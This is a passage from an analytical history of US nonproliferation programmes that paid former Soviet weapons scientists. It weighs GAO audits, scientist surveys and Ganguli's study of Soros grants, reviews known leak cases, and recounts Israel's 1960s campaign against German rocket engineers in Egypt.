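In response to the figures, Congress barred the laboratories from spending more than 35 percent of the IPP's money from fiscal year 2000 onward. For fiscal year 2001, it also barred the Nuclear Cities Initiative from spending more than 49 percent of its money in the United States.

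### Counting scientists and jobs

By April 2007 the Energy Department reported that the IPP had supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and created 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs. GAO checked both numbers in a 2007 audit. Its auditors selected 207 of the 929 projects, interviewed officials at 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes and 14 American companies, and asked the laboratories which people had received money on each project. Of the 207 projects, 42 had not yet paid anyone and 14 were inactive. Another 54 were too old or lacked reliable records, because the department did not collect lists of participants before 2000. The remaining 97 projects had 6,453 participants.

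More than half of these people, 3,472, had claimed no weapons experience. They had received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to participants. The Energy Department's guidance required at least 60 percent of the people on each project to have relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects did not meet this requirement. Officials at five laboratories thought the minimum was 50 percent, and one at another laboratory did not know of any minimum.

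These figures are self-reported. To get paid, participants had to declare whether they had weapons experience and choose a code for it, which their institute's director and then a government ministry certified. The Energy Department objected that such declarations were a poor guide, because people who had done secret work might not admit to it. It said that financial records for all its projects showed that most participants had weapons experience. GAO could not check this and doubted that the department had analysed all the records in the time it took to comment on the draft.

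The department's objection is partly justified. Three laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their backgrounds, so they relied on personal knowledge and anecdote. But their judgment could be badly wrong. An official at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory was confident that his $250,000 project on microorganisms supported former biological weapons scientists. When GAO's auditors visited the Russian institute in July 2007, the project leader told them that neither he nor the institute had ever done biological weapons research. The department cancelled the project that month.

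The lists of participants also changed after the department reviewed them. One project to look for useful biological compounds began with 27 proposed participants and eventually paid 152. On a Ukrainian project to develop straw-burning boilers, the department reviewed 18 people, but the project paid 24, only five of whom had been on the original list.

Birth dates are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to discuss secret work. About 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed. GAO reasonably thought they were unlikely to have contributed to Soviet weapons programmes.

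The 97 projects were not a random sample, and GAO acknowledged that its findings could not be applied to the IPP as a whole. But even if everyone outside the sample had weapons experience, about a fifth of the 16,770 people in the department's total had not claimed any.

The job figures were even weaker. The Energy Department based them on an annual survey of companies and institutes, whose answers nobody audited. An official at one large American company told GAO that he had estimated its jobs by dividing what the firm spent at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of a Russian engineer in its Moscow office. Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part-time, and the department counted these even if the scientist also stayed at a weapons institute.

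The department credited one project, on thorium fuel for nuclear reactors, with 510 jobs at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow and elsewhere. More than 400 of these depended on a separate Energy Department contract. When both sources of money ended, no more than 12 people were still working on anything related to the project.

In another case, the department reported 350 jobs from projects to produce radioactive isotopes at the Institute for Nuclear Research, which has a branch at Troitsk, near Moscow. Institute officials told GAO that commercial work from these projects employed no more than 160 people there, most of them part-time. They could not account for jobs at other institutes that had taken part. The Energy Department replied that the officials had offered to get more documentation, including on the other institutes, and that GAO had declined. It said it had since confirmed the figure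 of 350.

GAO admitted declining the offer, on the grounds that the officials had said they were not the source of the number. This was a strange reason to turn down evidence about jobs at other institutes. But the department did not give GAO the information it claimed to have used to confirm its figure. The case therefore shows that there were far fewer than 350 jobs at this institute, but not how many there were elsewhere.

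Even if the count of 2,790 jobs is accurate, the IPP had spent about $110,000 per job. This measure is crude, because much of the money paid for temporary research that was never meant to create permanent jobs. $110,000 is still a lot compared with the few hundred dollars a month that a scientist in the region could live on in 1994.

### Why the programmes settled for engagement

Weiner argues that jobs were scarce because the programmes drifted from redirection to engagement. Engagement made sense at the beginning, because it takes time to train people and find business partners, but it was also much easier. The managers of the IPP and the Science Centers could tell a sceptical Congress that they had engaged tens of thousands of people, whereas the number of jobs was a few thousand at most. They counted scientists, investment by partners, patents and licences, but they kept no accurate count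 of jobs and didn't check how many still existed after several years.

This changed who received the money. The people most in need of redirection were older specialists whose pay had collapsed and whose skills were of little use in the new economy. A manager who only needed good temporary research could instead choose younger people with more useful skills, many of whom expected to stay in the weapons complex. Weiner thought these younger people were not a proliferation risk, because they had secure jobs. Italian officials planning a smaller European version of the Nuclear Cities Initiative in 2001 also considered older scientists the greater risk and intended to concentrate on them.

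Weiner also argued that each agency handled job creation the way it handled its normal business. The Defense Department applied its purchasing rules. The State Department, which was responsible for American participation in the Science Centers, cared about good relations among the countries funding the centers, so it worked more on reaching consensus about projects than on finding the scientists who posed the greatest risk or the best commercial prospects. When the Moscow center set up a scheme to attract outside partners and create jobs, more than 90 percent of the money came from US government agencies, and most of those agencies wanted short research contracts.

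The Energy Department's laboratories had considerable power over the IPP and fought over its money. The seven smaller laboratories complained that the "three gorillas", Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, favoured big projects that were unlikely to create jobs. The big laboratories replied that the "seven dwarfs" knew too little about weapons and only wanted bigger budgets. None of the laboratories paid much attention when headquarters asked for better records.

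The programmes also failed to coordinate. Only some staff who dealt with biological weapons drew up a common list of the scientists and institutes they wanted to reach, and the programmes could not rule out that two of them were paying for the same work. Managers from different programmes separately asked to visit the same secret facilities. Some Russians concluded that the Americans were more interested in spying than in creating jobs, and the lack of jobs made this easier to believe.

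GAO's 2007 audit supports Weiner on coordination. The State Department had criteria for deciding when an institute no longer needed help, such as whether it paid salaries regularly and could attract other funding. The Energy Department had no such criteria, and it was supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department had already decided no longer needed help. After the State Department decided in 2003 that one of them, the Kurchatov Institute, could manage without American aid, the institute won six new IPP projects, some with a related company.

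Weiner went further and claimed that the United States would have struggled to create jobs even with full Russian cooperation, much more money from Congress and agreement at home that the spending was worthwhile. This is harder to accept, because neither programme created many jobs, although the laboratories had a great deal of power in the IPP and little in the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which headquarters ran. The initiative's managers also counted jobs, not just research grants, and looked for investors. Their failure suggests that closed, remote cities in a weak economy were poor places to start a business, however the agencies behaved. Weiner herself acknowledged that converting weapons facilities is inherently difficult, especially in a country with little experience of markets.

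Some institutes found civilian work without much help. The Institute of Applied Physics in Nizhny Novgorod had worked on missile tracking and submarine detection for the Soviet military. Its defence orders fell to zero, and it cut its staff from about 2,000 to 1,100. By 2007, its officials told GAO, it was in good shape and had created several successful companies. The institute received some American money through IPP projects, but GAO found that many of the institutes it visited had built commercial relationships outside the IPP. Russia's economy had been growing by about 6 percent a year since 1998. Better management could probably have created more jobs in the 1990s, but nobody can say how many, because no well-run programme operated under the same conditions.

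### The charge of subsidising weapons institutes

Waller (1999), in *Subsidizing Russia’s nuclear scientists*, made a more serious complaint than waste. He argued from GAO's first audit that the IPP had paid people who were modernising Russia's nuclear weapons and developing illegal chemical and biological ones. He wrote that Senator Jesse Helms, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had commissioned the audit because he could not get straight answers from the administration.

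Congress then banned the IPP from paying scientists working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them. As GAO described it, this ban did not cover people working on nuclear weapons. Congress also banned payments to scientists and engineers who had never worked on WMD. That rule was hard to reconcile with the Energy Department's own guidance, which allowed up to 40 percent of a project's participants to lack relevant experience.

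In its 2001 audit, GAO reported that most of the scientists paid by the Nuclear Cities Initiative were still working on Russia's WMD and receiving a government salary. This doesn't mean the American money led Russia to make more weapons, since the government was already paying these scientists, though poorly. The American pay may have kept some weapons designers from quitting for better work elsewhere in Russia, but none of the audits measured this.

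The 2007 audit supplied better evidence for a related charge, that the IPP may have maintained the workforce whose knowledge it was supposed to contain. Officials at ten of the 22 institutes told GAO that IPP money helped them recruit and retain younger scientists. They were worried about losing these scientists to the United States and Western Europe, and few of them saw any danger that staff would go to a hostile state. Western governments had no security reason to stop a young physicist from moving to Germany. GAO thought that helping the institutes recruit and keep young scientists could prolong the risk indefinitely, because there would always be new people for the Americans to worry about.

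The Energy Department answered in a letter that GAO published with the audit. It pointed out that no rule excluded young scientists, and said projects sometimes needed them in order to succeed and thereby attract the former weapons scientists. It also said only one of the institutes GAO had visited still did weapons work. GAO replied that more than one institute had mentioned such work and that many did research that could be applied to weapons.

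Some officials at Livermore defended paying young people, arguing that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next and that the IPP should therefore include scientists of any age or experience. Tacit knowledge does pass on this way, but that is also a reason to want young scientists to leave a weapons institute, because those who stay can learn from its older designers. The argument is stronger for an institute that has given up weapons altogether, because a young chemist there has less to learn about making them and a successful civilian project might keep the institute from returning to weapons work.

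Scheinman gave the department's broader defence to a House subcommittee in January 2008. He agreed that Russia's economy was stable and that scientists leaving the country was no longer the greatest concern. But he argued that some risk remained, even if it was low, and that the United States had to make weapons expertise harder to get as long as other states wanted it. The department would concentrate on the institutes with the most relevant technology, look for projects that improved the security of nuclear materials, and ask Russia to share the costs. It had already begun to work in Iraq and Libya.

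He did not answer the recruitment charge in his testimony, and his main argument would justify paying scientists more or less forever, because some government will always want weapons. He promised that by the end of the fiscal year the department would explain more clearly how the programme would end. But he rejected GAO's call for a fundamental reassessment, saying that the department had done its own in 2006. GAO considered that review out of date, partly because it had covered all the department's work with weapons scientists at a time when the Nuclear Cities Initiative still existed.

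Weiner accepted many of the auditors' criticisms but objected to how politicians used them. Members of Congress can request an audit and try to influence its outcome by choosing its scope and timing. GAO investigated the Nuclear Cities Initiative twice in the programme's first few years, before anyone could reasonably have expected much from it. In 2008 critics seized on the IPP's funding of an institute that also worked on Iran's civilian reactor at Bushehr. Some claimed, inaccurately, that the United States was paying for an Iranian weapons programme.

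Weiner thought that the threat of new restrictions was always on managers' minds and influenced the goals they set. A manager who expects a hostile audit has good reason to choose a research grant over a new business, because the business may fail, while the grant almost always provides a participant to count. Weiner suggested that nongovernmental organisations should review such programmes regularly, and that the agencies should publish their criteria for choosing projects as well as their results.

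Her complaint about timing is reasonable for the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which was less than six months old when GAO published its first audit. It doesn't excuse the IPP, which had been running for 13 years by the 2007 audit and still had no reliable count of the jobs it had created.

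## Whether the programmes kept expertise from spreading

American agencies counted the scientists they had paid and, less reliably, the jobs they had created. Neither number measures how many of those people would have sold their skills to another government without the money, because nobody can observe what they would have done. Researchers have instead asked Russian scientists what they would consider doing, and compared those who received grants with those who did not.

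### Asking scientists whether they would go

In 2002 and 2003 the Livermore analyst Deborah Yarsike Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state (*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, 2005).

In her Wilson Center lecture, Ball put the share at 21 percent and named Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea as examples of the countries she meant. Among scientists who had received Western grants, 12 percent were willing to move to one of those four countries for work, compared with 25 percent of those who had not received grants. She concluded that "the programs work".

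Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less likely to consider such a move. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as likely as their colleagues to consider it. This is only mildly reassuring, since the people with the most dangerous knowledge were apparently no less open to moving.

The Atomic Energy Ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed the designers of Russia's nuclear warheads, who had worried Western governments most. The State Department paid for the survey through its ISTC programme, to evaluate that programme. Ball's laboratory also took part in the IPP. Both of her and Gerber's main findings, that the danger persisted and that grants reduced it, were arguments for continued funding, though none of this means that they distorted anything.

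The answers are hard to interpret. Considering a job does not commit anyone to taking it, and the question was about work in the scientist's own field, which might not involve weapons. A chemist who would have taken a teaching post in Tehran could truthfully have said yes. Others who would have considered a job may have said no because they did not want to admit it to a stranger. Scientists living partly on Western grants had an extra reason to give the answer they thought Western governments wanted, so the groups' answers could have differed somewhat even if the grants changed nobody's plans.

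### How much of the gap the grants explain

Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied. The groups with and without grants each had about 300 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap between them. With the usual margin of error, the true difference would be between 7 and 19 points, but the range would be wider if colleagues at the same institute tended to answer alike.

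A bigger problem is that Western funders did not award grants at random. A scientist who won one had usually heard about it, written a proposal and persuaded Western reviewers that the work was good. Scientists who could do all that probably had better prospects than their colleagues to begin with, and would have been less tempted by a job in North Korea even without a grant.

An invented example shows how far such selection could go. Suppose that half of all scientists have good Western contacts. Of these, 8 percent would consider working in one of the four countries, compared with 29 percent of the rest. Suppose also that grants change nobody's mind. If well-connected scientists make up 80 percent of grant winners and 20 percent of everyone else, the expected results are:

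- grant winners: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 29 = 12.2 percent
- everyone else: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 29 = 24.8 percent

These figures almost exactly match Ball's, even though the grants in this example had no effect. The gap that selection produces is the difference between winners and others in the share of well-connected people (here 60 percentage points), multiplied by the difference in willingness between well-connected people and the rest (here 21 points). The sorting in this example is probably more severe than in real life. If well-connected people made up 65 percent of the winners and 35 percent of the others, selection would produce a gap of about 6 points, half of what Ball reported.

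Selection could also have hidden part of a real effect. Ambitious and mobile scientists may be more likely both to apply for grants and to consider jobs abroad. The survey also reached only people still at Russian institutes. If a grant had persuaded a biologist to stay, he would have been in the sample as a recipient, while a colleague who was equally inclined to leave but had no grant might already have gone.

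Ball and Gerber had some evidence against the simplest version of the selection argument. In a conference paper with the same title as Ball's Wilson Center lecture, they reported that Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to work in such countries. If talented scientists were simply less tempted, Russian grants should have shown the same pattern as Western ones, since winning them presumably takes talent too. But good English, friends at foreign universities or sympathy for the West would help a scientist much more in winning a Western grant than a Russian one. Statistical adjustment can remove the influence of measured characteristics, such as age and sex, but it helps much less with differences in how scientists felt about Americans before receiving their money.

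The unsuccessful applicants are a better comparison group than all the scientists without grants, because they too had heard about Western money and wanted it enough to apply. Comparing them with the winners therefore removes much of the difference between people who seek Western support and people who don't, but it doesn't remove whatever made reviewers prefer the winners' proposals. Rejection by Western reviewers may also have made the unsuccessful applicants more willing to work for the West's enemies. If so, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of the grants, because it would partly measure the harm done by rejection.

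Only about 72 applicants were unsuccessful, so any percentage for them alone would have a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Ball's 25 percent figure combined them with the much larger group who had never applied.

Ball's percentages are also not quite consistent. If half the sample had grants, the overall share should be 18.5 percent, the average of 12 and 25, but she put it at 21. An overall share of 21 percent would mean that only about 31 percent of the sample had grants. She and Gerber may have weighted the sample, left out people who skipped a question, defined willingness differently in the two calculations, or adjusted the group figures for other characteristics. The discrepancy is much smaller than the 13-point gap between the groups, so it does not overturn the finding, but it is a reason not to treat the gap as exact.

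Grants probably made some scientists less willing to work in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, but the effect could be well under the 13-point gap. Even if the grants caused the whole gap, about one recipient in eight was still open to working in those countries.

### The nuclear and missile cities

Another survey did reach the closed nuclear cities. *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001) covered residents of five of them, including Sarov and Snezhinsk, and staff at missile enterprises in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev. Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist who specialised in migration, had studied the closed cities throughout the 1990s. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, commissioned the work.

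In the nuclear cities, more than 62 percent of employees earned less than $50 a month. Fifty-eight percent of the experts had taken second jobs, and 89 percent said their living conditions had worsened since 1992. Fourteen percent wanted to work outside Russia, and 6 percent said they were interested in moving "any place at all". One person who did not mind where he went said, "after all, I will be working, not robbing or killing".

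The missile specialists seem to have been somewhat better off. Only 28 percent had second jobs, and 67 percent reported a decline since 1992. Yet 25 percent wanted to emigrate, and 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex. If poverty were the main reason for wanting to leave, the share who wanted to emigrate should have been higher in the nuclear cities. The missile specialists may have found it easier to imagine leaving because they lived in or near open cities, under fewer restrictions. Staff of the nuclear cities may also have been more attached to their work, or more careful about what they told a sociologist.

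The 14 and 25 percent figures are weak evidence about proliferation, because they include anyone who wanted to work outside Russia, even in the United States. The 21 percent figure is closer to what Western governments feared because it concerns military work, but that work could still have been for a friendly country. Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001) quotes the Russian defence analyst Alexander Pikayev, who co-wrote the introduction to Tikhonov's book, as saying that many scientists had left the closed cities and that, fortunately, they had gone to the West.

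Tikhonov's results show how much hardship remained, but not whether the programmes worked, because he did not compare grant recipients with other people. Journalists at RFE/RL (2001) noted that his report came after almost a decade of Russian and Western efforts to prevent leaks. Even in Sarov and Snezhinsk, where much of the American effort went, it may not have made most people any less poor.

Pikayev and his co-author, Jon Wolfsthal, also worried, in the introduction to Tikhonov's book, that Russia might be unable to recruit and train enough specialists to keep its own arsenal safe. On that view, it was partly good news when a young physicist stayed at Sarov to learn from the older designers, although GAO's auditors had worried about such recruits.

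### What happened when scientists got $500

The best evidence on how money affected Soviet scientists comes from the grants that George Soros's foundation gave out in 1993. In *Saving Soviet Science* (2011), the economist Ina Ganguli used the foundation's crude rule for choosing recipients to study the grants. The foundation wanted to pay people within months and had no time for a careful review, so any scientist who had published at least three articles in approved journals since 1988 could apply and automatically receive $500, about a year's salary. Applicants also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, that they had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992, and that they had earned no more than $1,000 that year.

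Ganguli asked readers to imagine two physicists in Moscow, similar in age and specialty. Each had published two articles in 1992 and one earlier, the first physicist in 1988 and the second in 1987. Only the first could get the $500. Neither could have known at the time of the earlier article that an American financier would later count only articles published from 1988 onwards, so it was largely luck whether someone just met the requirement or just missed it.

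Economists call this method regression discontinuity. Scientists close to the limit should be alike on average, even in talent, ambition and foreign contacts, which are hard to measure. If careers differ sharply between the two sides, the grant is the likely cause. Ball and Gerber could not rule out hidden differences in this way, because no similarly arbitrary limit decided who received the Western grants in their survey.

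Not everyone who qualified applied, so scientists just inside the limit were only about 15 percentage points more likely to have a grant than those just outside it. They also published about 0.4 more articles on average from 1994 to 1997. Since the grant could affect only the people who received it, Ganguli divided the second difference by the first, which implies more than two and a half extra articles per recipient. Her full statistical model gave a lower estimate of 1.9 extra articles. Scientists just outside the limit averaged 1.7 articles, so even the lower estimate implies that a grant more than doubled a scientist's output.

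She also tested whether the method produced jumps where there should be none. Scientists on the two sides of the limit had similar career lengths and earlier publication records. She found no jump when she repeated the calculation for people with three or four articles, who all qualified for a grant whichever side of the limit their first article fell on.

The grants also kept people in research. Only about half of the scientists just outside the limit published anything between 1998 and 2002. Receiving a grant raised that share by 40 percentage points, and the effect was concentrated outside Moscow, where $500 bought more and other work was scarcer. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the journal version of the study, again concluded that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the limit and led scientists to stay in science.

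The effect on emigration was less consistent. The $500 could support a family that might otherwise have had to leave, but it could also pay for the journey abroad. Ganguli found no significant effect overall, but among scientists in Moscow who kept publishing, a grant cut the rate of emigration by 32 percentage points. The foundation's separate $1,000 grants for the teams of top-ranked scientists, however, seem to have helped the team leaders emigrate, probably because the leaders kept up their research and so remained attractive to foreign employers.

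Ganguli's study is strong evidence that a small sum could change a scientist's career when almost no other money was available, but weak evidence about whether weapons expertise spread. She counted a scientist as staying in science if he published at least one article in the period, and as emigrating if an article gave a foreign address. A missile engineer who moved to Iran and worked in secret would have stopped publishing, so her data would not distinguish him from an engineer who opened a shop. A biologist who stayed in Siberia, published regularly and sold weapons advice by email would count as a success.

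The aims of saving science and preventing proliferation can conflict. Schweitzer (2000), the ISTC's first director, reports in *Swords into Market Shares* that tens of thousands of Russian weapons specialists left their laboratories to seek work as traders and handymen in the cities. Russian science lost a great deal. But a weapons designer who becomes a handyman gradually loses his tacit knowledge and trains no successors, so he is a smaller proliferation risk, unless the work pays so badly that he considers offers from abroad.

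Her estimates also apply to scientists with only two or three recent articles in the open literature, who mostly did basic research. A senior weapons designer with a secret career and a state salary might have responded differently to $500.

### Known leaks and near misses

Schweitzer wrote in 2000 that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets so far. The known cases are few, and the facts of most are unclear.

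In the largest case, missile engineers from Miass tried to fly to North Korea in 1992. Pikayev and Wolfsthal, in Tikhonov's book, called it the only known attempt of its kind. They had some information that members of the group had already visited North Korea to check living and working conditions. If so, the recruitment was probably real and not simply the sting that the Office of Technology Assessment had suspected, even if the Russian authorities knew about it and chose a dramatic moment to stop it.

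Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* recounts an episode from the 1995 memoir of Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk. In March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. In May 1993 he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. He reportedly got no response. A senior biological weapons specialist was therefore ready to sell his skills to a foreign government, but apparently no one wanted to buy them.

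A Pentagon adviser told the same magazine that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want biological weapons. The 300 were a tiny part of the programme's former workforce, but they could have been a much larger share of those with the most useful skills. According to an unconfirmed rumour from mid-2000, three experts from an unnamed former Soviet republic had defected to the Taliban.

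The most disputed case is that of Vyacheslav Danilenko, who spent much of his career at the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert, whom it did not name, had helped Iran develop a system for detonating high explosives, of a kind that could be used in a nuclear weapon. It said that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives, and had also lectured on the physics of explosions. Journalists and outside analysts identified him as Danilenko, who denied having worked on nuclear weapons and said he was not a nuclear physicist.

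Danilenko may be telling the truth about his intentions. Explosives can turn carbon into diamond, and an engineer who learns to time and measure such explosions for industry also learns something useful for a bomb. Western officials who wanted to redirect weapons scientists hoped they would find civilian products like these diamonds, but a civilian project doesn't keep expertise from spreading if the customer is a government that wants weapons.

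The best-documented transfer of expertise was Russia's training of Iranian scientists and engineers, officially for civilian nuclear power. Much of that training may have had no other use, but neither grants nor exit bans would have stopped Russian instructors from teaching students whom their government had invited.

### Why there were so few known cases

The grants were probably not the main reason that so few scientists sold their expertise. The ISTC could not pay anybody until 1994, more than two years after the Soviet collapse, and very few scientists are known to have done so before then, so something else must have been holding most of them back. The promise of grants may have persuaded some to wait, but it is hard to believe that it persuaded nearly all of them. Two of the clearest approaches, the flight to Pyongyang and Domaradskij's offers, do date from before 1994, which fits the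 idea that grants later helped.

Patriotism was probably one restraint. Ball found that Russian scientists generally felt responsible for how others used their research and put Russia's national interests above their own. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later analysis of the same survey, describes such norms as common but far from universal, and weaker among younger scientists, which matches Ball's finding that older scientists were less willing to go. However, patriotism works best when a scientist thinks a foreign job would hurt Russia, and it offers little protection when the Russian government is selling reactors to the country offering the job.

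State controls mattered in 1992, when Russian officers stopped the missile engineers at the airport. The nuclear designers in the closed cities were under tighter control, and most respondents in Ball's survey approved of restrictions on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Controls could also help explain why the missile specialists, who lived more freely than the nuclear designers, were more often interested in emigrating and made the one known attempt to leave as a group. Controls are a less convincing explanation in the case of biologists, since several hundred of them emigrated, and they could do little to stop a scientist from sharing what he knew by phone, fax or email.

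It is also possible that few governments wanted these people. Carrigan's history of nuclear programmes supports this, since foreigners seldom did a significant part of the work, and so does the lack of response to Domaradskij. But North Korea was ready to take dozens of missile engineers, and Pikayev and Wolfsthal wrote that several developing countries of concern had invited nuclear physicists. Demand may have been stronger for missile experts than for nuclear experts, perhaps because a state can test and use missiles without first obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium.

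There may also have been many cases that nobody detected. American intelligence officials believed that some thefts of nuclear material had gone unnoticed, and leaks of knowledge are much harder to spot. When thieves took 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, there was missing metal to look for, but nothing goes missing from an institute when a scientist explains something to a foreign visitor.

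The slow progress of the likely buyers is some evidence against a large hidden flow of expertise. Iran, North Korea and Libya all failed to shorten their nuclear development times significantly, which would be surprising if each had secretly hired a team of experienced Soviet designers. They could still have hired a few useful consultants. Slow nuclear progress is also weak evidence about biological weapons, since a successful biological programme could remain hidden for years.

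Russia's economic recovery can explain why the danger faded after about 2000, but not why so little expertise spread in the earlier years, when scientists were growing their own vegetables. The recovery also coincided with other changes. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* links Russian scientists' loss of political influence to economic change, the growing power of the security services and the commercial success of the nuclear industry. A weapons designer in 2008 was therefore likely to be both better paid and more closely watched than in 1993, and it is difficult to say whether pay or surveillance kept him in Russia.

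These explanations apply to different groups. Exit controls and loyalty were probably the main reasons the nuclear designers stayed, and those designers also received a large share of the grants. The grants could have made more of a difference among biologists and missile engineers, who were freer to leave, but few of the scientists on the early ISTC grants were biologists.

### The missing comparison

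Even a well-designed study would have struggled to measure the grants' effect on defections, because defections are so rare. Suppose that one weapons scientist in a thousand would have sold his expertise without a grant, and that grants halved the risk. There would be five sales among 10,000 scientists with grants and ten among 10,000 identical scientists without them. If the grants had no effect and the same fifteen sales were divided between the two groups by chance, a split at least that uneven would still occur about three times in ten. Researchers who found this result could not be confident that the grants had worked. They would also have had to find every sale, and for some types of weapon the whole country did not have 10,000 comparable scientists.

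Yet preventing those five sales might well have justified the whole cost of the programme. Neither the lack of statistical proof nor the absence of a mass exodus therefore shows whether the grants worked. Officials who wanted better evidence had to study something more common than defection, such as foreign job offers, departures from an institute or, as Ball and Gerber did, scientists' willingness to go.

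A full comparison would also count any harm the grants did. Lincoln Daily News (2011) quoted a critic who thought the aid had probably undone whatever good it achieved, because it supported weapons institutes. Testing that claim requires the same missing information about what would have happened without the money.

The Science Centers were well placed to collect some of this evidence. Some of the proposals their reviewers rejected must have been nearly as good as the ones they accepted. The centers could have recorded the reviewers' ratings and checked, a few years later, where the scientists just above and just below the cutoff were working. This would have been close to what Ganguli did with Soros's publication rule, and it would have covered people with weapons experience. It would also have needed the Russian government's cooperation, which was never certain for questions about what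 weapons scientists did outside their grants. The centers had been making grants for about eight years before Ball and Gerber began what Ball believed was the first systematic comparison of participants with nonparticipants.

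## Offers and threats to weapons scientists in other countries

The Science Centers could pay former Soviet weapons scientists because the host governments agreed to it. Governments have also tried to stop scientists in other countries from working on weapons without such an agreement, or after the government there had fallen or changed its policy. In the 1960s Israel tried to drive West German rocket engineers out of Egypt with threats and bombs, while West Germany offered them jobs at home. The United States offered civilian work to scientists in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, and in Libya after its government gave up its weapons programmes. In June 2025 Israel killed a large part of the senior staff of Iran's nuclear weapons effort.

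### German rocket engineers in Egypt

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted missiles after the Suez war of 1956, but the Soviet Union refused to sell him any. He turned to unhappy scientists at a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart, according to NTI's *Egypt Missile Overview*. Three of them, Eugen Sänger, Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke, came to Cairo in 1960 with designs based on German wartime rockets and a French rocket. Pilz said the German rocket group never had more than about 20 members. Several hundred other Germans and Austrians worked on jet aircraft nearby.

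The first attempt to get the rocket engineers back was a threat to their jobs. *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (Riegler 2014), a history based on Austrian, German and Swiss archives, reports that the West German transport minister, whose ministry subsidised the Stuttgart institute, demanded that it dismiss everyone involved in the Egyptian work. Sänger, the most eminent of the engineers, gave up his work in Cairo in 1961 and later got a chair in Berlin. The others moved to Cairo permanently. The threat worked on Sänger, who had a career to protect in Germany, but it gave his colleagues even less reason to stay there.

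In July 1962 Egypt tested its rockets and paraded them through Cairo. Nasser said they could reach almost to Beirut, a range that would cover all of Israel. Pilz later claimed that he had been hired only to teach, and had built training rockets, but Israeli intelligence had obtained a letter in which he ordered parts for 900 missiles.

The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, first sent the engineers threatening letters. When these failed, it began the campaign now known as Operation Damocles. In September 1962 Heinz Krug, who bought parts for the rocket group, disappeared in Munich, and nobody has found him since. In November a letter bomb badly injured Pilz's secretary. The next day a parcel bomb in the mailroom of the rocket factory killed five Egyptian workers and injured ten. Neither bomb killed or injured a German rocket engineer. In February 1963 a gunman in the German town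 of Lörrach fired at Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist, but the bullet lodged in his woollen scarf.

The campaign became public in Switzerland. On 2 March 1963 an Israeli, Joseph Ben-Gal, and an Austrian, Otto Joklik, met Goercke's two adult children in a Basel hotel. Ben-Gal told them that their father would get a chance because he was not a Nazi. He said Goercke would be safe if he stopped work and returned to Germany by the end of the month, but that otherwise nobody could guarantee his safety. Ben-Gal wanted the daughter to fly to Egypt within three days and persuade him. The Swiss authorities had bugged the conversation and arrested both men. A Basel court convicted them of coercion but sentenced them to only two months in prison, partly because it accepted that Ben-Gal believed his country was in mortal danger.

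Joklik was a large part of the reason Israeli intelligence believed this. He had worked briefly for Egypt, and in October 1962 he walked into the Israeli embassy in Vienna and offered to talk. He described secret projects to fill warheads with radioactive cobalt and to build two atomic bombs. Israeli experts doubted that any of it was technically possible, but the head of the Mossad, Isser Harel, thought the danger proven. After the arrests Israel's defence ministry looked at the evidence again, found no sign that Egypt was making weapons of mass destruction and concluded that Joklik was a charlatan. Harel resigned on 25 March. (Much of the inside story comes from journalists close to the Israeli security services who seldom cite documents, and Riegler warns readers to treat it with caution.)

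West Germany had said since 1962 that it had no legal way to stop citizens from taking private jobs abroad. It also had reasons not to look for one. The foreign ministry feared that Arab governments would retaliate by recognising East Germany, and officials argued that Nasser would simply replace the Germans with experts from the Soviet bloc. On 26 March 1963, about three weeks after the Basel arrests, the chancellor's senior official, Hans Globke, suggested finding the scientists other work, since the constitution left little room for a law. Israel's campaign may have influenced the embarrassed West German government more than it influenced the engineers, most of whom were still in Cairo.

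About 100 specialists left Egypt in the spring of 1964. By then West Germany was expanding a rocket test site at Lampoldshausen and had joined a European project to build a satellite launcher, so engineers could go home to well-paid work in their own field. Goercke and several others did, and Pilz followed in 1965.

### What ended the Egyptian programme

Accounts differ on who caused the programme's decline. NTI says that Israeli covert and diplomatic pressure ended West German participation by mid-1965 and deprived Egypt of help it needed. FAS's *Egypt* says that the West German government ended the cooperation in 1966. The journalist Ronen Bergman, quoted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, combines the two explanations, saying that nearly all the scientists accepted West German job offers, "perhaps in fear for their lives".

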